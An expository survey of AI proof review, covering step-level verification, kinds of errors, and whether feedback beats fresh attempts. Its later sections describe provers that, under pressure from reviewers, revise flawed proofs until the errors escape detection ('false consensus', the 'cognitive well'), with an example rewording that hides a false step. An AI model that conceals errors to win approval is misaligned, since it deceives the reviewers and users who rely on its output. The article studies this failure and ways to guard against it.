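AI reviewers could read the remaining manuscripts quickly, but a reviewer that reads a whole proof at once can easily pass a plausible but wrong step. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested step-by-step checking on 21 proofs from the first batch of First Proof. Experts had accepted eleven of them. The other ten, including OpenAI's answer to problem 2, were flawed.

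Sun's agent splits a proof into small steps and tries to write out each one in full. For every step, it separately lists what the step takes from the proof itself, the outside results it uses, and the trivial facts it needs. Each outside result must come with an exact statement, a proof or precise source, and a note on why it applies. The agent may not replace the original argument with a better one, since that would hide a fault in the draft.

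Each step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" once the agent has supported everything the step uses, and "flawed" only if the agent can show a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. The agent re-examines the supposed flaw before rejecting the proof. It accepts a proof only when it has verified every step, and gives up after five attempts in a row without progress.

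The idea is that a false step may look fine to a reader but is hard to expand, because it has no valid derivation. The table gives averages over three runs. A rejection of a flawed proof counted only if the reviewer also found a real fault.

| Reviewer | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
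| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

The agent did well to reject all ten flawed proofs, but ten is a small sample. A reviewer that passed a quarter of flawed proofs would still reject ten in a row about 6% of the time. The agent and the simpler method of reading sentence by sentence each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The agent caught one more flawed proof but accepted one fewer valid one.

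The extra flawed proof was one of Aletheia's answers to problem 7, and all the simpler reviewers passed it repeatedly. Sun attributes this to false claims that looked rigorous and came from an area where the models had too little knowledge to object. If this is right, requiring a reviewer to find a source for every outside claim helps most in fields where the reviewer's knowledge is weakest.

The comparison is harder to interpret because Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, with no special procedure. Sun suspects that Gemini's training included online discussions of First Proof. This is plausible, since the problems had been public for months, but a better prompt or a different model might also be enough to explain the result. Telling these explanations apart would require proofs of new, unpublished problems.

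#### The three valid proofs

The agent failed to verify three proofs that experts had accepted. Two were answers to problem 10, which involves a positive semidefinite matrix. The agent did not verify these two because they divide by the matrix's diagonal entries, which can be zero, as in the 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 0 and zeros elsewhere. Experts in the area assume that the diagonal entries are positive, because they are for the matrices that arise in practice.

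The third proof concerned a subgroup of a semisimple Lie group (a type of continuous symmetry group). The proof works only if the subgroup is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it faithfully. Researchers in this field take that for granted, although the general definition doesn't imply it. The agent verified the proof when Sun gave it the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

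Whether these objections are false depends on what the problem means. The agent correctly followed the literal definitions, but people in the field use the terms the way the experts did. In a useful report, the agent would have noted that this step needs positive diagonal entries and asked whether the problem includes that condition, which an author could have answered in a minute.

### Seven kinds of error

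Nobody has measured how often reviewers catch each kind of error, so the ratings below are judgements based on individual cases. The column for AI reviewers is the less certain of the two.

| Kind of error | Human experts | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic slip or wrong sign | Find it easily if a quick test exposes it, but often miss it in a long calculation | Probably better if they work through each line, but there are no separate figures |
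| Missing case | Notice a missing main case, but can overlook small exceptions | Good at looking for exceptions, including some that experts rule out by convention |
| Unmet hypothesis | Reliable for theorems they know well | Unreliable unless they have to check each hypothesis |
| Cited theorem weaker than claimed | Reliable if they know the source; non-specialists may well miss it | Unreliable, even when told to check citations |
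| Hard step passed over | Very good, since they know where the difficulty lies | Mixed; they can be satisfied by a confident summary |
| Misread problem | Very good, especially if they know the answer | Good at comparing the wording, worse at guessing what an ambiguous question means |
| Wrong definition | Very good in their own field | Poor for recent or specialised concepts |

#### Slips, missing cases and unmet hypotheses

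For problem 4, System D stated two inequalities about a pair of four-dimensional boxes. A referee saw that both were false by scaling the boxes by a factor c. This multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. The referee could see this without following the rest of the argument.

This test wouldn't find a wrong sign, because changing a plus to a minus doesn't change how a term grows. Finding one may require repeating the calculation or trying an example in which the two signs give different answers. People get tired of doing this over many pages. For the routine parts, a program that does algebra exactly would be better than either kind of reviewer.

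Whether reviewers catch a missing case depends on how much was left out. On problem 6, System D divided the proof into cases, dealt with an easy one and finished with an unjustified claim. All three referees rejected it. But the experts who labelled Hard2Verify passed the false claim about cutting up a rectangle, which fails when there are just three pieces. A reader who pictures the typical case can easily agree with a general claim without trying the small exception.

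On problem 2, System D also applied a theorem whose hypothesis wasn't met. Schwartz's published theorem covers bands that bend without stretching, but the maps in the new problem change the lengths of the triangles' edges. The referees noticed immediately. The error was unusually easy for an expert to find because Schwartz had chosen the new maps so that nobody could apply his theorem directly.

#### Citations that claim too much

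All three referees rejected System C's proof for problem 5 because of one citation. The problem was to determine whether a random process has at most one equilibrium, meaning a probability distribution that stays the same as the process runs. The proof required a property to hold from every starting point, but the result it cited gives the property only from *almost every* starting point, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating this fault.

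A simpler process on the numbers from 0 to 1 shows why the exceptions matter. From any number except 0, the process jumps to a number chosen uniformly at random. From 0, it stays at 0. The process is uniformly distributed after one jump from almost every starting point, but it has more than one equilibrium. The uniform distribution stays the same after each step, and so does the distribution that puts all the probability on 0, as does any mixture of the two. Every equilibrium except the uniform one puts some probability on 0, the starting point that "almost every" leaves out. The proof for problem 5 had to rule out something like this, and the citation did not address it.

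A wrong citation can be harmless. On problem 2, System C credited a smooth construction of a Möbius band to a paper whose construction is less smooth. A later paper contains a smooth one, so the author can fix the proof by changing the reference. A reviewer therefore has to check both whether the source contains the cited statement and whether the statement is true and available elsewhere. On problem 3, System C failed both checks. Neither of its key lemmas was in the cited sources, and a slightly weaker form of one would imply an open conjecture.

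AI reviewers should be able to do much of this checking, since it requires access to the literature and patience, but they have been disappointing. Rethlas's reviewer, for example, missed the faulty survey citation described earlier. Sun's requirement to write down the exact statement seems sensible, because the difference between "everywhere" and "almost everywhere" is easy to see when both statements are written out.

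#### The hard step

Referees in the second batch often saw proofs that covered routine parts in great detail and rushed through the hardest part. For example, System C's answer to problem 8 was readable and mostly careful, but the crucial step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to the claim.

An expert finds such a gap by knowing where the proof should be difficult. If the difficult step takes only two lines, the proof either contains a brilliant idea or is missing something. A reviewer who checks only whether each sentence looks reasonable may miss the gap. Many correct lines can even mislead the reviewer by making the whole proof look careful.

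System A's answer to the same problem shows how hard it can be to grade a gap. The answer included an unproved claim that a certain formula describes a sequence of matroid-like objects, and cited two sources for it. One source proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They came up with some ideas but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to recommend major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected the answer. If the system had been able to revise its answer after review, the referees' ideas for a proof would have been much more useful to it than the grade.

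#### Misread problems and wrong definitions

System D tried to prove that the answer to problem 1 was no, when it is yes, and also tried to prove a false statement for problem 8. On problem 4, System B proved a weaker theorem than the one it was given. Referees caught all three errors, but this was easier because every problem already had a human solution. On an open problem, referees have no known answer to check a proof against.

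An AI reviewer can check whether a theorem matches the original question whenever the question is clear. A wrong definition is harder to catch, because the theorem's wording may still match the question perfectly. For problem 10, System D invented a definition of proper proximality and supported it with a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in the required generality. A specialist sees this at once. An AI reviewer that has rarely encountered the term might accept the definition and then correctly verify everything that follows from it. A formal checker would do the same, as the earlier examples of mismatched definitions show.

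First Proof is a test of provers, so it records the faults referees found but can't show how many they missed. Agreement among two or three specialists working independently is probably the best standard available for such proofs. But Abouzaid, an organiser, told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions are to check.

### False objections

Reviewers can also question steps that are correct. On problem 2, one referee found a step in System B's proof unclear, but further analysis showed that it follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. This caused no harm because the referees could talk to each other before the editors decided. In an automated loop, the prover might have rewritten the correct step.

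False objections become more likely as proofs get longer. Suppose a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to each correct step, independently of the others. In a correct proof of 100 steps, the chance of at least one false objection is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A loop that rejected every draft with an objection would reject most correct proofs of this length. This is why Sun's agent re-examines each flaw it reports and why OSVerify uses a separate validator.

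#### The missing overbar

A reviewer can also reason correctly about the wrong text. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which people had used a model's help to turn its arguments into manuscripts. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results. One assessment concerned a theorem about quantum games with many rounds played at once. An early review had found what looked like an error in a lemma, where the author seemed to have confused winning with losing.

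The lemma uses this condition:

(1/(n − |D|)) · Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ, where the sum is over the rounds i that are not in D.

Here n is the number of rounds, D is a set of rounds already selected, and W_D is the event that the players win every round in D. Wᵢ is the event that they win round i, and W̄ᵢ is the event that they lose it. The condition is that the average chance of losing a remaining round is greater than δ.

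The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw a condition about winning instead of losing. If the players win each remaining round with probability 0.95 and δ is 0.1, the real condition is 0.05 > 0.1, which is false. Without the bar, it becomes 0.95 > 0.1, which is true. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which could have a counterexample. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset manuscript.

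A second reviewer that read the same extracted text would have confirmed the objection, and a counterexample would have made everyone more confident in it. AI reviewers that receive the same damaged file all work from its errors, even if they come from different companies. It is safer to give reviewers the LaTeX source, where the bar is an explicit command, and to check any objection about a sign, index or complement against the typeset page.

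#### How far to trust the audit

Sienicki and Sienicki assessed a review project that they had organised themselves. They contributed to the reviews, including the one with the missing overbar, and they state that they are not independent. They published and explained the mistake, which makes the case more useful than if they had corrected it without comment.

They found more broadly that no confirmed serious error in any of the ten main results has survived re-examination. This finding is limited because the 18 documents vary in depth and don't come from 18 independent reviewers, and three of the ten results had only one assessment each. Neither assessment of a result on the volumes of convex bodies found an error, but one recommended minor revisions and the other major revisions, because parts of the analysis were too compressed to check. OSVerify, by contrast, found a nontrivial mistake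 in each of the eleven OpenAI preprints it reviewed. A report of no errors from a reviewer who checked only the structure and the constants is weak evidence against OSVerify's findings.

The auditors handle uncertain objections well. In one chapter, the manuscript describes an optimization as "direct" without giving the steps. The auditors classify this as an expository omission and ask for the derivation, since nobody has shown that the step is wrong. If the missing calculation later fails, they can reclassify it as an error. The prover therefore knows to supply the calculation rather than abandon a proof that may be correct.

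## Does feedback help more than another attempt?

Suppose a prover gets a certain theorem right in 30% of its attempts. A reviewer comments on 100 of its failed drafts, and the prover tries once more for each. About 30 of the new proofs will be correct even if the comments have no effect. It would therefore be wrong to credit the review with repairing 30% of the drafts, because trying again without comments would have worked as well.

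To find out what the comments contribute, an experimenter has to run the same prover under several conditions with the same computing budget. In one, the prover starts afresh without the flawed draft. In another, it gets the draft without any comment. In the rest, it gets the draft with a bare "this is wrong", with the location of the fault, or with the fault and an explanation. If the prover does better with the location than with the bare verdict, the location was useful. But unless it also does better than the fresh start, the user could have done as well by discarding the draft and starting over. A run with a comment about some other proof also helps, since almost any extra text can change what a language model writes.

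*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) separated the effect of revision from that of a new attempt when one model revises another's draft. On multiple-choice questions, most of the gain seemed to come from a stronger model solving the problem again. Giving that model the question directly could work better than asking it to revise a weak draft. On programming tasks, even a draft with no meaningful content helped by providing a structure, but the content of a weak draft could do harm.

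### Self-correction research since 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied models that tried to correct their answers without outside feedback. The models struggled to fix their reasoning and sometimes did worse after revising. This makes sense because a model that can't tell whether its answer is right will sometimes replace a correct one.

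Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, traced the problem to the models they tested, which were generally poor at finding mistakes, even unambiguous ones. When told where the mistake was, the models did better on all five reasoning tasks. Nobody knows the location beforehand in a research proof, but a small classifier the researchers trained found mistakes better than a large model did, even on kinds of task it hadn't been trained on. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of this research, concluded that self-correction works with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning.

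Models still had trouble locating errors and using feedback in 2025. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the error in a solution to a word problem, even when they were given a correct solution for comparison. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models detailed feedback based on the true answers. Their accuracy improved, but less than it would have if they had used all of the feedback. Most of the remaining errors occurred because models failed to incorporate clear, accurate feedback.

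Since then, AI reviewers have become much better at finding errors. In Sun's test, GPT-5.4 usually found a real fault in the flawed First Proof answers. Lean supplies reliable external feedback without using anyone's time, and some developers now train provers to repair proofs. The old result that models can't correct themselves is therefore a poor guide to current systems. But it is still unclear whether correcting a draft works better than writing a new one.

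### Repair and retrying in Lean

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, October 2026) is the most careful comparison. Li and Li tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with its thinking mode switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model that specialises in Lean. They used olympiad-level statements from MiniF2F, choosing ones that Qwen usually fails to prove. Lean checked every answer, so the results don't depend on a fallible reviewer.

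For each problem, the same failed proof was used throughout, and the model was asked for four new proofs under each condition. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once and how often it returned its own failed proof, unchanged except for comments and spacing.

| Added to the theorem | Qwen solved, of 167 | Qwen copied | DeepSeek solved, of 137 | DeepSeek copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
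| Nothing | 15 | – | 29 | – |
| Instruction to produce a correct, complete proof | 45 | – | 34 | – |
| Instruction and notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | – | 35 | – |
| Both, with Lean's error message | 41 | – | 30 | – |
| Both, with another problem's error message | 39 | – | 32 | – |
| Both, with the failed proof | 18 | 16.6% | 14 | 60.8% |
| Both, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 11.4% | 12 | 53.8% |
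| Both, with the failed proof and another problem's error message | 26 | 23.7% | 16 | 55.8% |
| Both, with another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 0.6% | 33 | 1.6% |

On a fresh attempt with a simple instruction, Qwen solved 27% of the problems and DeepSeek-Prover solved 25%. When asked to repair the failed proof, given the correct error message, Qwen solved 24% and DeepSeek-Prover only 9%. Qwen's difference is small enough to be due to chance, and its total number of correct proofs was almost the same (106 with repair and 110 without, out of 668).

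The failed proof itself seems to lower the success rate. Adding it to the prompt cut the number of solved problems from 33 to 18 for Qwen and from 35 to 14 for DeepSeek-Prover. Adding a failed proof of a different theorem had no clear effect, so the extra length of the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Models given their own failed proof often repeated it, and none of those copies passed. This copying may explain the lower success rate, but Li and Li say they haven't shown that it does.

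Qwen did benefit from the correct error message once the failed proof was in the prompt. The message raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40, while a message from another problem raised it only to 26. But 17 of the 22 extra problems were among the 50 whose failed proofs used Lean 3, an obsolete version of the language. In nearly all of these, the error was about the old keyword "begin". The message helped in these cases by showing that the proof used the wrong version of Lean, which has little to do with mathematics. On the other 117 problems, the correct message raised the total only from 10 to 15, and fresh attempts solved 14.

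DeepSeek-Prover may have had the opposite problem. For 18 of its failed proofs, the error message flagged as unknown a name that was valid in an older version of Lean's library but has since changed. The message located the fault exactly, but that is little help if the model can't produce the new name. A human familiar with the library would have supplied it.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence about feedback, because wording also had a large effect. Qwen solved 46 problems when given only the notice of failure, but only 33 when given both the notice and the instruction. When Li and Li kept the instruction but replaced the notice with sentences of random words, Qwen solved between 42 and 49. A study that compared one feedback prompt with one retry prompt could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of feedback.

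#### Up to 64 attempts

Li and Li also let each model continue for up to 64 attempts on its own set of eleven problems, with ten runs per problem. In the repair runs, the prompt included recent failed proofs and their error messages, with the oldest removed when the prompt became too long.

After four attempts, Qwen had solved about 25% with repair and 24% with fresh attempts. After 64, it had solved 44.5% with repair and 62.8% with fresh attempts. DeepSeek-Prover reached 24.5% with repair and 75.3% with fresh attempts. With only eleven problems, the 95% interval for Qwen runs from repair being 42 points worse than fresh attempts to 5 points better, so repair might have been no worse for that model. For DeepSeek-Prover, the whole interval favors fresh attempts.

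Runs that kept the error messages but not the failed proofs did about as well as fresh attempts, scoring 63.6% with Qwen and 67.3% with DeepSeek-Prover. When Qwen's prompt contained its past proofs without the error messages, about 74% of its attempts exactly repeated an earlier proof. Adding the correct error messages reduced this only to 66%.

Comparing repair with fresh attempts by number of attempts favors repair, because its prompts are much longer. For Qwen, a repair prompt averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. With an equal budget of 200,000 tokens, repair trailed fresh attempts by 26 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek-Prover. When the budget included only the tokens the model wrote, Qwen's repair matched fresh attempts at 20,000 tokens but never outperformed them.

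These results are a good reason to leave raw failed proofs out of the prompt unless a test shows that they help. They are weaker evidence about the large reasoning models used in research loops, which might make better use of a failed proof. Li and Li mention a study by Requena and colleagues in which frontier models with library search and managed context did better with refinement than with repeated single attempts.

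### Training a prover to repair

A model that has practised repairing proofs can use Lean's messages better. *OProver* (2026) describes a prover trained partly on failed proofs and their repairs. Its developers fixed the total number of attempts and varied how many were made in each chain, so that 64 attempts could be 64 fresh proofs or four chains of 16 rounds. On most benchmarks, results kept improving up to 16 rounds, but on PutnamBench, the hardest, they peaked at around eight.

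This comparison is the strongest evidence here that repair can beat retrying, because the number of attempts is equal. It probably still favours repair somewhat, since later rounds use extra computation to process the earlier proof and Lean's messages. The same paper reports that removing the feedback lowered the larger model's success on PutnamBench from 11.3% to 7.0%. But that version also stopped after the first round, so the drop reflects the loss of both feedback and further attempts.

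*Compile to Compress* (2026) found a smaller benefit from training when each prover had one more attempt. Retrying independently brought the total to 277 solved problems, refining proofs with explanations from Claude brought it to 280, and using a model fine-tuned for refinement brought it to 284. The paper reports larger gains from repeated rounds of refinement, with further training on the failures from those rounds.

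Studies that don't compare feedback with an equal number of retries are harder to interpret. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) is one such study, on program verification. A loop invariant is a statement that remains true each time a program repeats a loop, and finding one is often the hard part of proving the program correct. With feedback on specific reasoning errors, GPT-4o-mini solved 199 problems that it had failed in all five unaided runs. But failing five times doesn't show that a sixth attempt would fail. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, all five would fail 59% of the time, and five more would solve 41% of the remaining problems. The feedback probably did help, since 70% of GPT-4.1's refinements moved closer to a correct invariant, but retrying might account for some of the 199.

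It isn't clear that a prover benefits from comments on its other drafts, either. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) tested this on prose proofs of 51 olympiad problems that had no accepted proof after the first round. After each round, a model summarised the lessons from all the attempts and reviews for a problem, and every later revision received the summary. After ten rounds, the summaries had not improved the final result, so the developers went back to giving each draft only its own feedback. Rethlas also keeps notes on failed approaches, and it would be worth checking whether these notes help its prover more than spending the same amount of computing on new attempts.

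### Three levels of feedback

Lean's error messages are usually much less informative than a good referee's report. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, varied how much detail the feedback gave. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions in programming, mathematics and logic, and had another model insert a small but serious mistake into each. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. The model that inserted the mistake also wrote three comments: one that gave the fix, one that only described the problem, and one that only said the answer was wrong.

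The table shows the share of revised answers that fixed the mistake, according to an AI judge that had seen the correct fix.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More detailed feedback helped both models, but it helped the weaker one far more. For Qwen3-8B, feedback that the answer was wrong added about 10 percentage points, a description of what was wrong added 6 more, and the fix added another 15. The paper's text gives different figures for that model, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the full fix, but the gain is similar.

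None of these tasks is a research proof. The mistakes are small changes to answers that were probably correct before, so each has a short fix that the commenter knows. A mathematician who finds a gap in a proof often does not know how to fill it, and so can offer only the middle level of feedback. The study also has no run that starts without the flawed answer, so it shows that a comment improves revision, but not that revision is better than solving the problem again. Li and Li's results for Qwen show that a comment can improve revision without making it better than a new attempt.

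Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that AI judges often fail to recognize when feedback has improved an answer. They took cases where a revision with feedback had fixed a mistake and a revision without it had not, and asked an AI judge which was better. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. In real conversations with users, it chose the answer that had addressed the feedback only 34% of the time, though the labels for this were much less reliable. Researchers who relied on such a judge could conclude that feedback doesn't help when it does.

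When Gemini 3 Flash itself was the judge, it picked the right revision 88% of the time on questions it could fix without help, but only 72% of the time on questions it could fix only with feedback. If the same is true of proofs, AI reviewers will be least reliable on the drafts where a prover most needs someone else's feedback.

### Twenty-six errors in Euclid

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, published in November, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in three separate runs, mainly to compare its style with that of human proofs. The model relied more on definitions and basic assumptions and less on previously proved theorems. An AI judge flagged 29 proofs as wrong. Two of the authors, both with mathematical training, confirmed 26 of the errors and dismissed three. The model then redid the 26 faulty proofs and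 all the errors disappeared, which at first sight suggests that feedback worked perfectly.

For the new attempt, the model received the proposition, the results it could cite, and "a summary of the error to be avoided", but no human proof. The paper doesn't say who judged the new proofs. It describes an expert review of the original errors and of a sample of other proofs, so the AI judge may have assessed the new proofs alone.

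No group tried again without the summary, but the other runs suggest what would have happened. Each of the 26 faulty proofs has two counterparts in the other runs, and 44 of these 52 proofs, or about 85%, had no confirmed error. No proposition went wrong in all three runs. The model tried again with the summaries until no errors remained, but the paper doesn't give the number of tries. If each new attempt without feedback had an independent 85% chance of success, all 26 would succeed about 1% of the time with one try each and about 54% of the time with up to two. Success on the first try would therefore suggest that the summaries helped, but without the number of tries, the result can't show whether they helped a lot or not at all.

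The three dismissed objections show the experts' value more clearly. They concerned two propositions about square numbers. The AI judge had marked Claude's proofs as incomplete because they left out cubes, which the human proof in the standard translation covers but the propositions don't mention. Without the experts, Claude would have been told to fix three correct proofs.

### What an expert's comment adds

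An expert's comment is most likely to help more than another attempt when it contains something the prover rarely produces by itself. If a prover has a 30% chance of finding the missing step on each attempt, ten attempts will find it 97% of the time, so a hint adds little. If the chance is one in a thousand, even 64 attempts will find it only about 6% of the time. Lackenby's way of filling the gap in the rejected group theory proof may have been a step the prover would rarely have found by itself.

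Reviewers can also show that a statement is false, which these benchmarks barely measure because their statements are supposed to be provable. Another attempt at a provable statement always has some chance of success, but no number of attempts will prove the pointwise-limit claim, which is false. A reviewer who supplies the counterexample xⁿ spares the prover those attempts. On an open problem, where nobody knows whether the statement is true, a counterexample could easily be more useful than any help with the proof.

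Retrying is also less attractive for prose proofs than for Lean proofs. Lean can identify one correct proof among 64 attempts with almost no human effort, but someone has to review 64 prose proofs. When correct drafts are rare, most of those that pass AI review can still be wrong, so an expert has to find the correct ones. Commenting on one promising draft may well take less of the expert's time than sorting through many new ones.

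On the other hand, new attempts are cheap. ChatGPT's answers in First Proof's second batch cost about $12 each, so if a day of an expert's time is worth $500, the same money would buy more than 40 attempts. To justify its cost, an expert's comment has to help more than those attempts and their automated review would.

The cases with research mathematicians described earlier can't show whether feedback helps more than another attempt, because nobody gave an identical prover the same budget without the expert's comment. First Proof doesn't provide this comparison either, since its second batch allowed no human help after the start. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repair rate from 30% to 50%, a proper trial would need about 90 flawed drafts in each of two groups. At two days per draft, commenting on the drafts in one group would take 180 days of expert time.

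A smaller trial could use the reports that First Proof's referees have already written on 22 failed submissions. An experimenter could return each submission to its prover with no comment, with the grade, with the location of the main fault, or with the full report, and use the same budget for fresh attempts as a comparison. Referees who didn't know which proofs came from which group could judge the results. The provers would have to be models that hadn't seen the published solutions. Twenty-two drafts are too few for a precise answer, but a large benefit from expert comments should still be visible.

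## When revision hides an error instead of removing it

Review can also make a proof worse. Zheng and colleagues report two ways this happens in the AI co-mathematician, neither of which involves changing the models' parameters. In what they call *false consensus*, the prover has a flawed argument that it can't repair, but it can't finish until every AI reviewer approves. It keeps revising, and sometimes ends up with an argument that is still flawed but whose errors the reviewers can no longer detect.

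In the other failure, the AI reviewers never approve the proof. The prover revises after each rejection, and over many rounds the argument fills up with invented reasoning. Users of such systems call this a "death spiral". Early users of the co-mathematician learned to recognise a workstream in this state and trusted its output less.

Both failures begin when a reviewer asks for something the prover can't supply. In the pointwise-limit draft, the reviewer objected that the choice of n depends on y. Since the claim is false, no honest revision can remove this dependence. But the prover could write, "As the functions converge throughout [0,1], choose n so large that fₙ is within ε/3 of f near x." The error is still there, but because the sentence doesn't mention y, a hurried reader is less likely to notice it.

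Zheng and colleagues say that false consensus is relatively rare, but they give no rate. The rate would be hard to measure because the system can't record an error that all its reviewers missed.

### Five chances to miss the same flaw

A review loop that stops at the first approval can accept a false proof even if the prover never gets better at hiding the flaw, because the reviewer only has to miss it once. Suppose an AI reviewer misses a certain flaw 30% of the time, independently in each round, and revision never repairs it. The reviewer catches the flaw in all of the first five rounds with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it accepts the flawed proof within five rounds with probability of about 83%.

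| Rounds | Flawed proof accepted, one approval needed | Flawed proof accepted, three approvals needed in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% |
| 2 | 51% | 5% |
| 3 | 66% | 8% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% |
| 10 | 97% | 24% |

This greatly reduces the value of an approval. In the earlier example, half of the drafts were correct, and the reviewer passed 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the flawed ones, so an approved draft had a 76% chance of being correct. If every rejected draft comes back for up to five rounds of review, the reviewer passes nearly all the correct drafts and 83% of the flawed ones. An approved draft then has a 55% chance of being correct, barely above the 50% before any review.

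Real revisions do repair some flaws. If each one has a 20% chance of doing so and the loop runs until the reviewer approves, the share of flawed drafts that end in false acceptance is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 68%.

If the reviewer misses only 5% of flaws, the same formula gives 21%. The outcome depends on whether the reviewer misses the flaw before the prover repairs it, so a revision loop is most dangerous on hard problems, where repairs are rare.

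Assuming that review rounds are independent could overestimate or underestimate the chance that a flaw eventually gets past the reviewer. A reviewer with a fixed blind spot would give the same verdict every time it read the same text, so resubmission would change nothing. But between rounds the prover revises the passage the reviewer objected to, which may hide the flaw better than random rewording would. A reviewer that remembers its objection and checks the reply should miss the flaw less often in later rounds.

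The calculation also connects the two failures that Zheng and colleagues describe. A prover that can't satisfy a strict reviewer goes through many rounds of revision, and each round gives the reviewer another chance to miss an error. Limiting the number of rounds helps, although in this example even five is far too many.

### The cognitive well

Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in competition mathematics in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*. They call a wrong solution a *cognitive well* when repeated revision has made it consistent enough that the reviewer dismisses its fatal flaws as minor slips. The reviewer often runs on the same model as the prover, and sometimes sees the same context. They contrast the well with a *cognitive plateau*, where the reviewer keeps finding flaws and the prover can't fix them all.

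In an earlier test of a loop that Huang and Yang built in 2025, the loop's own reviewer gave full marks in five separate calls to solutions for 28 of 30 hard olympiad-style problems. Most of these solutions were completely wrong. If the reviewer had a 30% chance of missing a flaw in each call and its misses were independent, only about one flawed draft in 400 would pass all five calls.

Dang and colleagues found one false acceptance when they ran the loop themselves, and they trace it to a loophole in the reviewer's prompt. The draft claimed two partial results about a functional equation and admitted that the last step was missing, but the reviewer still passed it five times. The reviewer was probably checking whether the draft's claims were correct, without checking whether they solved the problem. Because the draft disclosed the gap, this case is weaker evidence about hidden errors than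 it first seems.

#### Proving the missing step on its own

Momus, a system by Dang and colleagues, gets out of a cognitive well by testing the doubtful step outside the proof. It looks for statements that would complete a promising draft and writes each as a separate conjecture. Two provers that haven't seen the draft then work on it, one trying to prove the conjecture and the other its negation. Whichever statement they prove goes into a shared memory for the next attempts. One prover in each round starts without this memory, so that not every attempt follows the same idea.

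The pointwise-limit draft, for example, depends on this conjecture: if continuous functions fₙ converge to f at every point, then for any x and ε there is one n such that |fₙ(y) − f(y)| < ε for all y near x. Inside the proof, this is half a sentence in a familiar three-term argument. When it is posed as a separate problem, the natural step is to look for counterexamples, and the powers xⁿ from the earlier example provide one. Once the system has proved the conjecture false, it has a reason to abandon the draft rather than reword it.

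With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Momus scored 87.6% on the 30 problems at an average cost of about $9 per problem. To test the conjecture stage, Dang and colleagues removed it from a version that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the score fell from 55% to 34.3%. They gave the ordinary loop up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many as the full system used on its hardest one. On one problem, the version without conjectures got stuck after its reviewer gave a completely wrong solution 6 out of 7, while the full system solved it.

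That is good evidence that more rounds of ordinary review are a poor substitute. But the comparison removed the conjectures and the fresh context together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the fresh context. The benefit may also be smaller in research. Momus, presumably a version of this system, passed only one problem in First Proof's second batch, though timeouts disrupted its run.

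Dang and colleagues also found that the reviewer that agrees most with human graders isn't necessarily the best one to use in a loop. On 1,000 graded AI solutions, their usual reviewer passed 17.2% of the flawed ones. A variant that could see sample solutions agreed with human graders more often (50% of the time, against 28%), but it passed 26.9% of the flawed solutions and seemed to work less well in the loop. This may be because the chance of a false acceptance grows with repeated submissions. By the repeated-submission formula, that chance over five independent rounds is 61% with a miss rate of 17.2% and 79% with a miss rate of 26.9%.

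However, the stricter reviewer also rejected 26.1% of good solutions, compared with 8.8% for the variant. Dang and colleagues consider this acceptable because a false rejection only triggers another round and the system returns the best solution it has found, but another round can also do harm.

### How false objections damage correct drafts

A prover that complied with the objection about the missing overbar would have rewritten a correct lemma and risked introducing an error. The correct 100-step proof in the earlier example draws at least one false objection in 63% of reviews. If each resulting revision has a 10% chance of introducing an error, the proof has about a 15% chance of becoming incorrect before the reviewer accepts it.

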